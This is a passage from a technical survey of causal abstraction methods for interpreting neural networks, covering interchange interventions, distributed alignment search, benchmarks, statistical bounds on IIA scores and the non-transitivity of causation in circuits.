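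The researcher can instead undo the rotation, swap p, and rotate back. The neurons then hold 1.28 and 0.60, and the output is 1, as predicted. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. Each neuron's new value depends partly on its old one, so their theory needs a broader kind of intervention that can modify a variable's existing function instead of only replacing it with a constant.

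Not every such modification isolates a sensible unit. Geiger and colleagues require that, as with ordinary interventions, changing two different features gives the same result in either order, and changing one feature twice has the same effect as making only the second change. If features correspond to directions in activation space, as many researchers assume, a rotation is enough to separate them, but the theory permits any reversible translation. Researchers usually have to learn the translation from data, and a sufficiently flexible one can produce a match with almost any high-level model.

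### Approximate abstraction

The formal condition is all-or-nothing, and it will rarely hold exactly for a large network and a small model. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a graded version that combines a measure of how far apart two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the results, such as an average.

One example is a model that adds two whole numbers after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model's answer is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and is otherwise correct. Its average error over all 100 pairs is 4.5.

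*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, judges an approximation by its largest error instead of its average error. An average can hide rare, serious errors that matter in a safety assessment. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, and note that a safety assessment might require perfect faithfulness on some inputs and less on others.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the most common special case. It scores each swap 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not, then averages the scores. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. For the network that stores y + z in L3, ordinary accuracy is 100%. But if the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the hypothesis that L3 carries x + y has an IIA of 6.7%, and all of those matches are coincidental, such as the one with the source [2,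 7, 6].

### Two other tests

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the high-level model only to decide which activations should be interchangeable, and doesn't intervene on it. If L3 carries x + y, its activation on [2, 2, 7] should be able to replace its activation on the base [1, 3, 5] without changing the output of 9, since x + y is 4 in both cases. A network that stores y + z in L3 would return 1 + 9 = 10 and fail. Parts that the hypothesis omits receive activations from random inputs, because according to the hypothesis they don't matter. The procedure continues back to the input. It treats a part that feeds into two later parts as two copies, so that each copy can have a different source.

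Locally consistent abstraction checks one step of the computation at a time, without following the effects further through the network. It needs an explicit translation from activations to high-level values. For each high-level variable, the researcher computes the corresponding activations in the network and translates them into a value. The researcher then translates the activations for the variable's causes and uses the high-level model to compute the variable from them. The two values should agree.

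Each of the three tests accepts some hypotheses that another rejects:

| Hypothesis | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hidden neuron of the adding network keeps a copy of the whole input | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A network that averages two identical circuits uses only one of them | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| An elaborate circuit feeds into an output that never changes | Accept | Accept | Reject |

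In the first row, suppose the hypothesis is that L1, L2 and L3 each hold all three numbers and that the output is the average of their three totals. This gives the right sum on every ordinary input. Causal scrubbing permits a swap only between inputs on which the variable has the same value. Because each variable here holds all three numbers, those inputs must be identical, so the swap changes nothing and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention on L3 shows that the hypothesis is wrong. It predicts (9 + 9 + 15) / 3 = 11, but a network that stores x + y in L3 returns 14. Researchers could remove this weakness by extending causal scrubbing to permit other swaps.

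An example for the second row is a network that computes the full sum twice and averages the results. A hypothesis that includes only the first copy predicts 15 when the researcher replaces that copy's 9 with 15. The network returns 12, because the other copy still holds 9. A local check on ordinary runs finds no disagreement, since the two copies are always equal. Whether to reject this hypothesis depends on its purpose. It correctly describes one way the network gets its answer, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to change the answer by changing that copy.

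The interchange test should also swap several variables at once, which early versions did not do, because a network can contain copies of the same circuit. If five identical circuits decide the output by majority vote, changing only one of them does not affect the output.

The third row follows from comparing only outputs. If the output is constant, no swap can affect it, so the high-level model can contain any circuit and still pass. A local check examines the intermediate values and would reveal that the circuit isn't there.

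The tests can also give different results when small errors grow. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, while the high-level model does the same calculation with less precise numbers. Each step of the model would be nearly right, but its final positions could be completely different from the network's. A local check would then show a small error, while the other two tests would show a large one.

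### When two inputs always agree

A high-level model can be wrong about what causes the output and still pass the test if the inputs never distinguish the right cause from the wrong one. Suppose a network has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X1 is the only input that affects the output.

The high-level model is a chain of three variables, Y1, Y2 and Y3, each copying the one before. Suppose a researcher correctly matches Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but wrongly matches Y1 with X2. If the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the only interventions are on the middle variable, every test succeeds. For example, when the input is (0, 0) and X3 is set to 1, X2, X3 and X5 are 0, 1 and 1. The high-level model gives the same three values when Y1 is 0 and Y2 is set to 1. The high-level model therefore counts as a valid abstraction, even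 though this matching wrongly makes X2 the cause of the output.

Something similar could easily happen with subject–verb agreement. If the two nouns in every test sentence were both singular or both plural, as in "The manager near the doctor" or "The managers near the doctors", a causal model in which the second noun determines the verb form might pass, even if the network used only the first.

In this case, varying the inputs separately reveals the mistake. On (1, 0), the high-level model predicts an output of 0, but the network returns 1. The high-level model would also fail the stricter definition of constructive abstraction, which requires every high-level intervention to have a counterpart in the network. Setting Y1 to 1 corresponds to setting X2 to 1. Doing that while X1 remains 0 leaves the network's output at 0, but the high-level model predicts 1. The puzzle arises only because the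 researcher has excluded such interventions.

One could also keep the model and add the condition that X1 and X2 are equal. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still be wrong about the mechanism, which matters if the goal is to understand how the network computes its output.

Varying the inputs is only a partial answer, because many properties of real text tend to occur together, and researchers can only separate the ones they have thought of. However many inputs they test, the network could also behave differently on one they didn't. An explanation should therefore state the range of inputs tested and which properties the researchers varied independently.

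### Compositional accounts

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, unify these definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They describe a causal model as a diagram of boxes (the mechanisms) joined by wires (the variables). They define abstraction as a consistent translation between queries about two models, such as what the output will be for a given input if someone sets S1. Exact transformations, constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and their distributed version are all special cases of this definition.

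Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions of translation. An upward abstraction maps a specific change in the network, such as giving L3 a particular activation, to its high-level meaning. A downward abstraction maps a high-level operation, such as setting S1 to any value, to the part of the network that should be changed. Researchers usually write the definitions in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental. It is also closer to practice, because researchers write the high-level model first and then look for its variables in the network.

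Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter standard, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires each high-level function to match its own part of the network. For the adding network, the function S1 = x + y would have to match the computation from the inputs to L3, and the final addition the computation from L1 and L3 to the output. This resembles the step-by-step check in locally consistent abstraction. They prove which groupings of the low-level variables allow such a match, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet the standard.

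Beckers and Halpern defined strong abstraction, which does not require each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, such groups always exist anyway. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), an earlier categorical account, gives examples of strong abstractions that lack these groups and so are not constructive. If trained networks contain similar cases, a researcher could fail to find a separate part of the network for a variable even though the high-level model is correct.

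## Finding the variables in the network and scoring the match

In the adding network, only three neurons could carry a variable. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers at every position after every layer, and a variable could be stored in one of them, in a group of them, or in a pattern across all of them.

### Why a variable is seldom one neuron

Training adjusts a network until its outputs are right, and doesn't favour giving each variable its own neuron. The next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, so it can use a weighted sum of 50 neurons as easily as the value of one. A variable may therefore lie along a direction that combines many neurons, as in the network with the 20-degree rotation.

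In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues learned the rotations that best separated the variables in two trained networks. Most of the resulting axes did not line up with individual neurons. A researcher who tests only individual neurons could therefore reject a correct high-level model.

### Trying sites one by one

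The simplest search is to list candidate sites, patch each one, and keep the site with the highest IIA. A site can be a layer's whole activation at one token, the output of an attention head, or a group of neurons. This search needs no training, and testing every layer of a 26-layer model at one token takes 26 patched runs per pair of inputs, so it is a sensible first step for finding roughly where a variable might be.

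But a whole activation usually carries more than one variable. If the adding network held both S1 and w in one vector, patching that vector would replace both, and the output would be the source's sum, 15, instead of the predicted 14. To isolate S1, the researcher has to patch only part of the vector, and the number of possible parts grows very quickly with the vector's size. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 of 32 neurons. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all, at about a second each, would take 19 years for a network small enough to train in minutes.

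### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, looks for a rotation instead of a group of neurons. The researcher chooses a site and a number k, and DAS learns a rotation matrix R such that swapping the first k rotated coordinates gives the output that the high-level model predicts.

Write h_b and h_s for the site's activations on the base and source inputs, and P for the operation that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. The swap is

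h_new = R⁻¹( R h_b + P(R h_s − R h_b) )

and DAS chooses R to minimise

Σ CE( network's output on b with h_new, high-level model's output on b with X set to its value on s )

The sum covers many pairs (b, s), and X is the high-level variable. CE is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. One training step on the agreement example goes like this:

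1. Take "The manager" as the base and "The managers" as the source. With the subject's number swapped, the high-level model predicts "are".
2. Run the network on both inputs and store h_b and h_s.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the first k coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and finish the run on the base. Suppose the network gives "are" a probability of 0.2. The loss is then −ln 0.2 = 1.61.
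4. Calculate how small changes to R would affect the loss, and adjust R in the direction that lowers it. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Small adjustments work because a nearly correct rotation gives a nearly correct output. In the 20-degree example, the two recovered values should add up to 2 after the swap. They add up to 1.77 if the chosen direction is off by 20 degrees and 1.94 if it is off by 10.

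Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. Their network had learned the task from examples, unlike the hand-built one. It had three hidden layers and answered perfectly, even for objects that weren't in its training data. They compared three high-level models, all of which also solve the task. The table gives the highest IIA in the first hidden layer.

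| Intermediate variables | DAS | Best group of adjacent neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 50% | 46% |

These results are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to train the rotation. Chance is about 50%, so the network's first layer seems to represent the two comparisons but not the identity of the first object. By the third layer, the DAS score for the two comparisons had also fallen to about chance, probably because the network had already combined them into an answer.

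A site can get a perfect score even if the network has not computed the variable there. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their high-level model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and DAS matched it with an IIA of 100%. A second search, within the coordinates DAS had found, recovered the identity of a single word with an IIA of 98%. The site held the two words separately, and later layers could work out the entailment from them. In the object-matching network, the same second search scored only 51%, which suggests that the network had replaced the objects with the result of comparing them.

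DAS took 502 seconds per layer on the object task, compared with 31 seconds for trying 32 groups of neurons, and the researcher has to repeat it for every site and every k. It suits cases with a few plausible sites and a high-level model that can label thousands of pairs. DAS searches for whatever rotation raises the score, so it can reach a high IIA even in a large untrained network, and its results need separate checks.

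### Learning how many coordinates to swap

For an activation with 1,024 coordinates, a complete DAS search would need 1,024 runs, one for each k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with a version called Boundless DAS. It gives every rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and the new value of a coordinate is

(1 − weight) × base value + weight × source value

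For a single variable, the weight of coordinate i is roughly sigmoid((b − i)/β), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the boundary b along with the rotation, while β shrinks on a schedule. With b = 100 and β = 10, coordinates 80, 100 and 120 have weights of 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. With β = 1, the weight of coordinate 80 is almost 1 and that of coordinate 120 is almost 0. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary DAS swap with a learned k.

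They used it on Alpaca, a language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. At that time, researchers had tested causal abstractions only in small networks trained for one task. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two prices, and otherwise no. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models that solve the task:

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
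|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower price, and is it below the upper one? | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint between the prices | 70% | about 60% |
| The price range as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

The first two models fit far better than the others, and they are compatible because the second only adds a variable to the first. The best sites for the comparisons were around layer 10, shortly after the amount, and later at the last token before the answer. When the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5–10% of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

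Wu and colleagues then kept the rotation fixed and changed the prompts. A rotation learned with prices of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 95% with prices of $2.51 and $5.51. IIA was 83% when they added irrelevant text before the question or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These results are stronger evidence than the original scores, because a rotation that only pushed the network towards the word "yes" would not work when the answer is "True".

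Boundless DAS is the better choice when the activation is large and the researcher doesn't know how many dimensions a variable needs. It still requires a separate run for each layer and token. Wu and colleagues tried only seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, and each rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries to learn.

### Matching effects with optimal transport

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, address the cost of searching many sites. Their method compares what each variable does to the output with what each site does to it:

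1. Swap each high-level variable on a set of input pairs and record how the high-level model's output changes. Patch each site on the same pairs and record how the network's output changes.
2. Match variables to sites by optimal transport, a technique for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Each variable has an equal amount of mass to send to the sites, and sending it to a site with a very different effect costs more.
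3. For each variable, take the K sites that received the most mass, and use a second set of pairs to choose K and the strength of the swap.
4. Measure IIA on a third set.

In the adding network, with the base [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6], swapping S1 raises the output by 5 and swapping w raises it by 1. Patching L3, L1 and L2 changes the output by 5, 1 and 0. The best-matching plan sends S1's mass to L3 and w's to L1. Standard optimal transport would also force a third of the mass onto L2, so Chang and colleagues use a relaxed version when many sites are likely to be irrelevant. However, this version could also give no mass to a site that has no effect by itself because another site duplicates its function.

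PLOT can work in stages, first choosing among whole layers and then looking for smaller sites inside the chosen layers. It can also pass the chosen layer to DAS. Chang and colleagues tested this on a network that adds two four-bit numbers, where the variables are the carries from one column to the next. PLOT alone reached an IIA of 93.6%. PLOT followed by DAS reached 99.1% in 15 seconds. Running DAS on every site gave the same score but took 55 seconds.

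On the task with two pairs of objects, PLOT scored 99.3% in 4 seconds, while DAS scored 99.7% in 184 seconds. PLOT used individual neurons without rotation. In the earlier comparison, the best group of neurons scored 60%, but that search covered only adjacent neurons, whereas PLOT can combine any neurons and scale the change it makes to them. The two papers used separately trained networks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the low score for neurons in the first study may be partly due to its limited search.

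### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for such methods. In its causal-variable track, a participant submits a site and a way of re-describing its activations, such as a learned rotation. The benchmark fixes the high-level variables and the pairs of inputs, and keeps some of the test data private. The tasks include arithmetic, school science questions and recall of facts about cities, and the language models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

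One task has prompts such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", followed by four options. The high-level model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, in the base and the second option, X, in the source. Swapping in the source's position should give B, the letter of the base's second option. Swapping in the source's letter should give X. The benchmark needs pairs like this to tell the two variables apart.

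Mueller and colleagues found that DAS performed best and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to describe an activation with a few features out of a very long list. The result is not surprising, because DAS trains directly on the variable, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about which variable matters. But it is evidence against the hope that such features will turn out to be the variables of a causal model.

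Chang and colleagues later compared more methods on the multiple-choice task, using Google's Gemma-2-2B. In the table, "masking" means learning which directions from a fixed list to swap, and principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

| Method | IIA, position | IIA, letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS on every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
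| PLOT, then DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
| Masking of principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |
| Masking of sparse autoencoder features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 15 |
| Masking of neurons | 78.8% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 14 |

PLOT is most useful here for choosing layers for DAS, which makes the search 20 times faster but lowers accuracy by two points. By itself, it is slower than masking principal components and scores about the same. In an example run, most methods placed the position in layer 17 and the letter in layers 20 to 24, which is the order the high-level model predicts.

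Other new methods have also improved on the benchmark's first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear projections, though only one team entered the causal-variable track. A non-linear translation can find variables that no rotation separates, but with a greater risk of false matches. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes MFA, a method that learns features without supervision and then uses masking to select them. MFA scored higher than the other unsupervised methods on two of the tasks and was often competitive with supervised ones.

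### What an IIA score means

The IIA score that indicates no match varies with the task. If the correct answer after a swap is "yes" on 60% of pairs, a site that always pushes the network towards "yes" scores 60%. In the Alpaca study, the random rotations give a baseline of 60%, and the network's accuracy on the task gives a rough upper limit of 85%. The 72% for the price range is therefore (72 − 60) / (85 − 60), or about half of the way from baseline to limit. The 86% for the two comparisons is slightly above the limit, which is possible because a swap occasionally puts the network in a better state than its own computation did.

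Pairs on which the swap should change nothing can also inflate the score. If the base and source both have plural subjects, the high-level model predicts no change, so patching a part of the network that does nothing counts as correct. Chang and colleagues therefore report two scores for the object task, one for pairs that change the variable and one for pairs that don't. A site that fails the first doesn't carry the variable, and a site that fails the second carries something else as well.

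A high average can hide a group of inputs on which the explanation always fails. Suppose 80% of the test sentences have the subject next to the verb and 20% have a phrase in between, as in "The manager near the doctors". In half of all pairs of test sentences, the two subjects differ in number, so the swap should change the verb. For the first group of sentences, the network takes the subject's number from the site under test. For the second group, it uses a different mechanism, and patching the site has no effect.

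| Base sentences | Numbers differ | Numbers are the same | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject next to the verb (80%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase in between (20%) | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All sentences | 80% | 100% | 90% |

On the pairs that test the explanation, IIA is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%. An explanation that failed at random on one swap in five would get the same score. Including the easy pairs raises the total to 90% and the second group's score to 50%, even though the site plays no part in that group.

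The score also depends on which inputs the researcher allows. Wu and colleagues used only price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, because Alpaca made too many errors on others. That is reasonable, since there has to be a correct behaviour to explain, but their scores don't measure how Alpaca handles a range of 50 cents.

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation fails

In the sentence example, the two groups were known in advance. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a recipe for finding such groups from the results of the swaps:

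1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that any failures belong to the explanation.
2. Find a candidate site with DAS, patching or another method. A score well above chance but below 100% is worth investigating.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point. Connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output for every variable. Then look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist.
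4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. This tests whether the division holds beyond the inputs in the graph, and may show what the members of a bucket have in common.

Li and colleagues first tried the recipe on a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. They began with a high-level model that contained only the answer. DAS found an early site with an IIA of about 78%. The main bucket consisted of inputs on which "A and B" was false, so the answer equaled C. This suggests that the site carries C, and a rough calculation supports that. If the site carried only C, the result of a swap would match the high-level model's prediction whenever C is true in the source and 62.5% of the time when C is false, which gives an IIA of about 81%.

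They then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. The final model showed that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

The second task used prompts with ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the answer through a variable for the statement's position. Only 24% of the pairs were connected in the graph. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in the middle. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness by examining each position, but here it showed up in the graph. The group of inputs selected by position had an IIA of 90%, and the group selected by the network's internal features had an IIA of 98%.

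A high IIA within a bucket does not always show that the site carries the variable. On the task about cities, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city from its country and continent in Llama-3.1-8B. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but a bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities each reached about 98%. Swapping the language should change nothing when every city in a bucket has the same one, so a high score in such a bucket is no evidence that the site carries language. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the site separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general. Anyone using the recipe should check that the variable varies within each bucket.

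The recipe also needs someone to supply a task and a first hypothesis. Li and colleagues mostly tested explanations with one variable, and they warn that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Combining several high-level models

If an explanation works only for some inputs, a second one may work for the rest. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) pursue this idea in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. In the sentence example, one high-level model could cover adjacent subjects and verbs, and another, matched with a different site, could cover sentences with a phrase between the two. If both models were right for the sentences they cover, the combination would score 100%, compared with 80% for the first alone.

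A researcher could also leave the second group unexplained and report an IIA of 100% on 80% of the inputs. The researcher has to give both figures, since almost any model will score well on a small enough set of inputs.

The rule for choosing between the models is also part of the explanation. "Use the second model if a phrase separates the subject from the verb" is a claim about the network that further swaps can test. A rule that lists the inputs on which each model succeeded explains nothing, and with enough models it would always give a perfect score.

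### How many swaps are enough

An IIA measured on a few hundred pairs is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and calculates how far the estimate may be from the true average. If the number of swaps n is fixed beforehand, then with a probability of at least 95% the error is no larger than

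√( ln 40 / 2n )

For 1,000 swaps the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured IIA of 80% means a true value between about 76% and 84%. Reducing the margin to one point takes more than 18,000 swaps. For 50 independent swaps the margin is 19 points. The benchmark's multiple-choice task has only 50 examples in each test set, so a small difference between two methods on it is weak evidence that one is better. Comparing two methods on the same swaps usually gives a narrower margin for the difference.

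The formula fails if the researcher checks the result as it comes in and stops when it looks good. Asiaee gives wider margins that stay valid however often the researcher checks. With 1,000 swaps, the simplest version has a margin of 9.5 points instead of the formula's 4.3. A more refined version narrows the margin when the scores vary little, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in his experiments.

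A researcher may also want to test mostly swaps that seem likely to fail. This would normally bias the average, so Asiaee gives each result a weight that corrects for how often the researcher chose that kind of swap. If a kind of swap comes up four times as often as it should, each result counts a quarter as much. In his tests, this approach helped find failures but could make a high score slower to confirm. A researcher who tries many sites and reports the best one needs a further correction. With 20 sites, the simplest method is to allow each one a twentieth of the total error probability.

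The choice of interventions can matter more than the margin of error. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, and compared the smaller network with the original. When each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to confirm a score of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

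Even with these guarantees, an explanation may fail on every input in some group. An IIA of at least 99%, for example, still allows failure on every input of a kind that makes up 1% of the test. The guarantees also don't establish that the high-level model is the right one. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score accurately from identifying the causal structure, and his method only estimates the score.

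## Tracing causes back beyond the last step before the output

A high IIA can show that a site carries a variable, but not how the network computed the variable's value. Circuits trace the connections between parts, but they can also miss this computation, because most circuit methods select parts by their effect on the final output. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), the usual rule is to replace a part's activation and keep the part if the output changes significantly. Parts that only help to build an intermediate result can fail this test, which leaves a circuit made up mostly of causes close to the output.

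A circuit can leave out early features because each one has only a small effect on the output. Suppose ten early features each supply a tenth of a later feature's activation, and removing the later feature lowers the logit of the right answer by 2.0. Removing one of the ten then lowers the logit by about 0.2. If the researcher keeps only parts with an effect above 0.5, the circuit will include the later feature but none of the ten that produce it.

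### The hiker and the boulder

An early part can also affect a later part, and the later part the output, even though removing the early part leaves the output exactly the same. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, and Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, analyses it in detail. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and C be 1 if the hiker survives:

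B = A

C = B or not A

| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The boulder never falls | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The boulder falls, but something stops the hiker from ducking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The boulder never falls, but the hiker ducks anyway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The hiker ducks only because of the boulder, and survives only by ducking. But without the boulder, the hiker would also have survived. The boulder endangers the hiker but also makes the hiker duck, and these two effects cancel out.

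Something similar could happen in a network if an early part adds a misleading signal to the residual stream and a later part removes it. Ablating the early part removes both the signal and the need to correct it, so the output stays the same. Ablating the later part leaves the signal in place, so the output changes. The circuit would then include the later part but not the early one.

Even when there is only one route, the last event in a chain may also not depend on the first, though each step depends on the one before. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist who is about to detonate a bomb, so he presses the button with his left hand. The bite changes how he presses the button, and the explosion depends on his pressing it, but the bomb would have gone off without the bite. Likewise, replacing "managers" with "doctors" changes activations that the verb depends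 on, but the verb is still "are".

Some philosophers still want causation to pass along a chain. David Lewis defined it as a chain of dependences, which makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. According to *Causes and Explanations*, Hall holds that causation by production passes along a chain but causation by dependence does not. Ablation measures dependence, so arrows from A to B and from B to C in a circuit don't guarantee that changing A will change C. Mueller recommends treating each arrow as a claim about only the two parts it connects.

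### When dependence does pass along

Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives conditions under which such an inference is safe. Suppose B depends on A, and C depends on B. Then C also depends on A if some change to A changes B, and the new values of A and B together change C. In the toaster example, turning the dial to 3 instead of 9 keeps the bread from burning, and the alarm stays silent when the dial is low and the bread is unburned, so the alarm depends on the dial. The hiker example doesn't meet this condition because the hiker still survives if there is no boulder and the hiker doesn't duck.

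Halpern proves that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. But checking it means changing A and seeing whether C changes, so it doesn't save the researcher an experiment. He also gives a pair of conditions that depend more on the structure of the model. Together they guarantee that dependence passes along, although it sometimes does so without them:

- For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.
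- B lies on every causal path from A to C.

The terrorist example violates the first condition because the terrorist presses the button whether or not he is bitten. The hiker example violates the second because the boulder threatens the hiker directly.

Mueller argues that conditions like these will rarely hold between neurons. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone can seldom determine B's value. There are also too many paths. With 1,000 neurons per layer, two neurons have 1,000 paths between them through one intermediate layer and a billion through three. An exception would be a bottleneck that all the information has to pass through. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is one, but it is too coarse to interpret, and there is no obvious reason to expect bottlenecks among neurons, heads or sparse autoencoder features. Mueller suggests that dependence would pass through a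 bottleneck, but even a bottleneck may not be enough. Pressing the button is a bottleneck between the bite and the explosion, yet the explosion doesn't depend on the bite.

Early neurons usually have some effect on the output, because activations vary continuously and changing one will nearly always change the logits a little. However, researchers usually set a minimum effect size for including a part in a circuit, and Mueller points out that this makes parts with smaller effects look as if they aren't causes.

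### Cutting a connection instead of removing a part

Hitchcock shows how to isolate one of two causal routes that cancel each other out, using the example of a hiker who sees a boulder falling, ducks and survives. He adds a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck. He then holds that variable at 1, meaning the boulder is there, and supposes that it never fell. The hiker gets no warning, doesn't duck and dies. By this test, the boulder's fall helps the hiker survive because it prompts the hiker to duck. Hitchcock finds the reasoning correct but bizarre, since the boulder would have to appear from nowhere, and he prefers a model that leaves this possibility out.

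A researcher can easily perform the same operation in a network by removing A's contribution from what B receives and leaving it in place for every other part. In the hiker example, the boulder falls but the hiker doesn't notice it, so C becomes 0. Ablating individual connections can therefore reveal links that ablating whole parts would miss. But it may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, and it can still miss causes whose effects are too small.

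In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) responded to Mueller's argument by looking for whole paths. They divided each layer of GPT-2 Small into 29 units. For each text, they removed every connection they could without changing the most likely next token. They then looked for paths that often remained on texts requiring a particular skill but disappeared on altered versions of those texts.

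Two of the skills were induction, which means continuing a pattern that has appeared before, and taking information from the previous token, which induction requires. About 74% of the induction paths also appeared among the previous-token paths, which fits the idea that the network builds induction on the simpler skill. With three methods that select individual connections, the overlap was between 5% and 19%.

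In a second test, removing the paths for a skill reduced the network's agreement with its original answers to 8% or less, while removing 500 random paths left it at 18–30%, so the paths clearly matter. But removing the paths for any one skill had this effect on texts for all the skills, so the test doesn't show which skill each path supports.

Chen and colleagues claim that if A affects B, B affects C, and the whole path has an effect, then A affects C. The hiker is a counterexample if "affects" means that removing A would change C. Their method also first discards connections that don't change the predicted token, so it may lose causes with small effects. It is slow as well, because with 25 units to test in each of 12 layers, the algorithm has to check about 41,000 connections for every text. Chen and colleagues used it only on GPT-2 Small.

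### Making an intermediate result the target

Mueller's case study uses a simpler remedy. Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, predicts "4" after a numbered list that has reached "3". Marks and colleagues had explained this with a circuit of sparse autoencoder features, in which one mechanism copies earlier parts of a list and another promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism relied on a succession feature in layer 3, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature, so the circuit left out how the network recognises a sequence.

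Mueller kept the method and changed the target from the predicted token to the activation of the succession feature. Ablating nearly 600,000 candidate features one at a time would have taken too long, so the method estimates each effect from a gradient, the rate at which the target changes with the feature:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − original activation)

For example, if a feature has an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.3, setting it to zero should lower the target by about 0.6. Mueller used a more accurate version of this estimate and kept features with an effect above 0.4. The new circuit contained two chains leading towards the succession feature:

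| Layer | Features for numbers | Features for commas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specific numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas in lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences of numbers | Commas and items in comma-separated lists of numbers |

The upstream features also show that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, rather than to ordered lists in general. This is only one feature in a small model, and Mueller labelled the others by hand after looking at what activated them. Interventions could test those labels. If the layer 2 features detect increasing sequences, patching their activations from a run on "1, 2, 3" into a run on "3, 1, 2" should make the succession feature more active.

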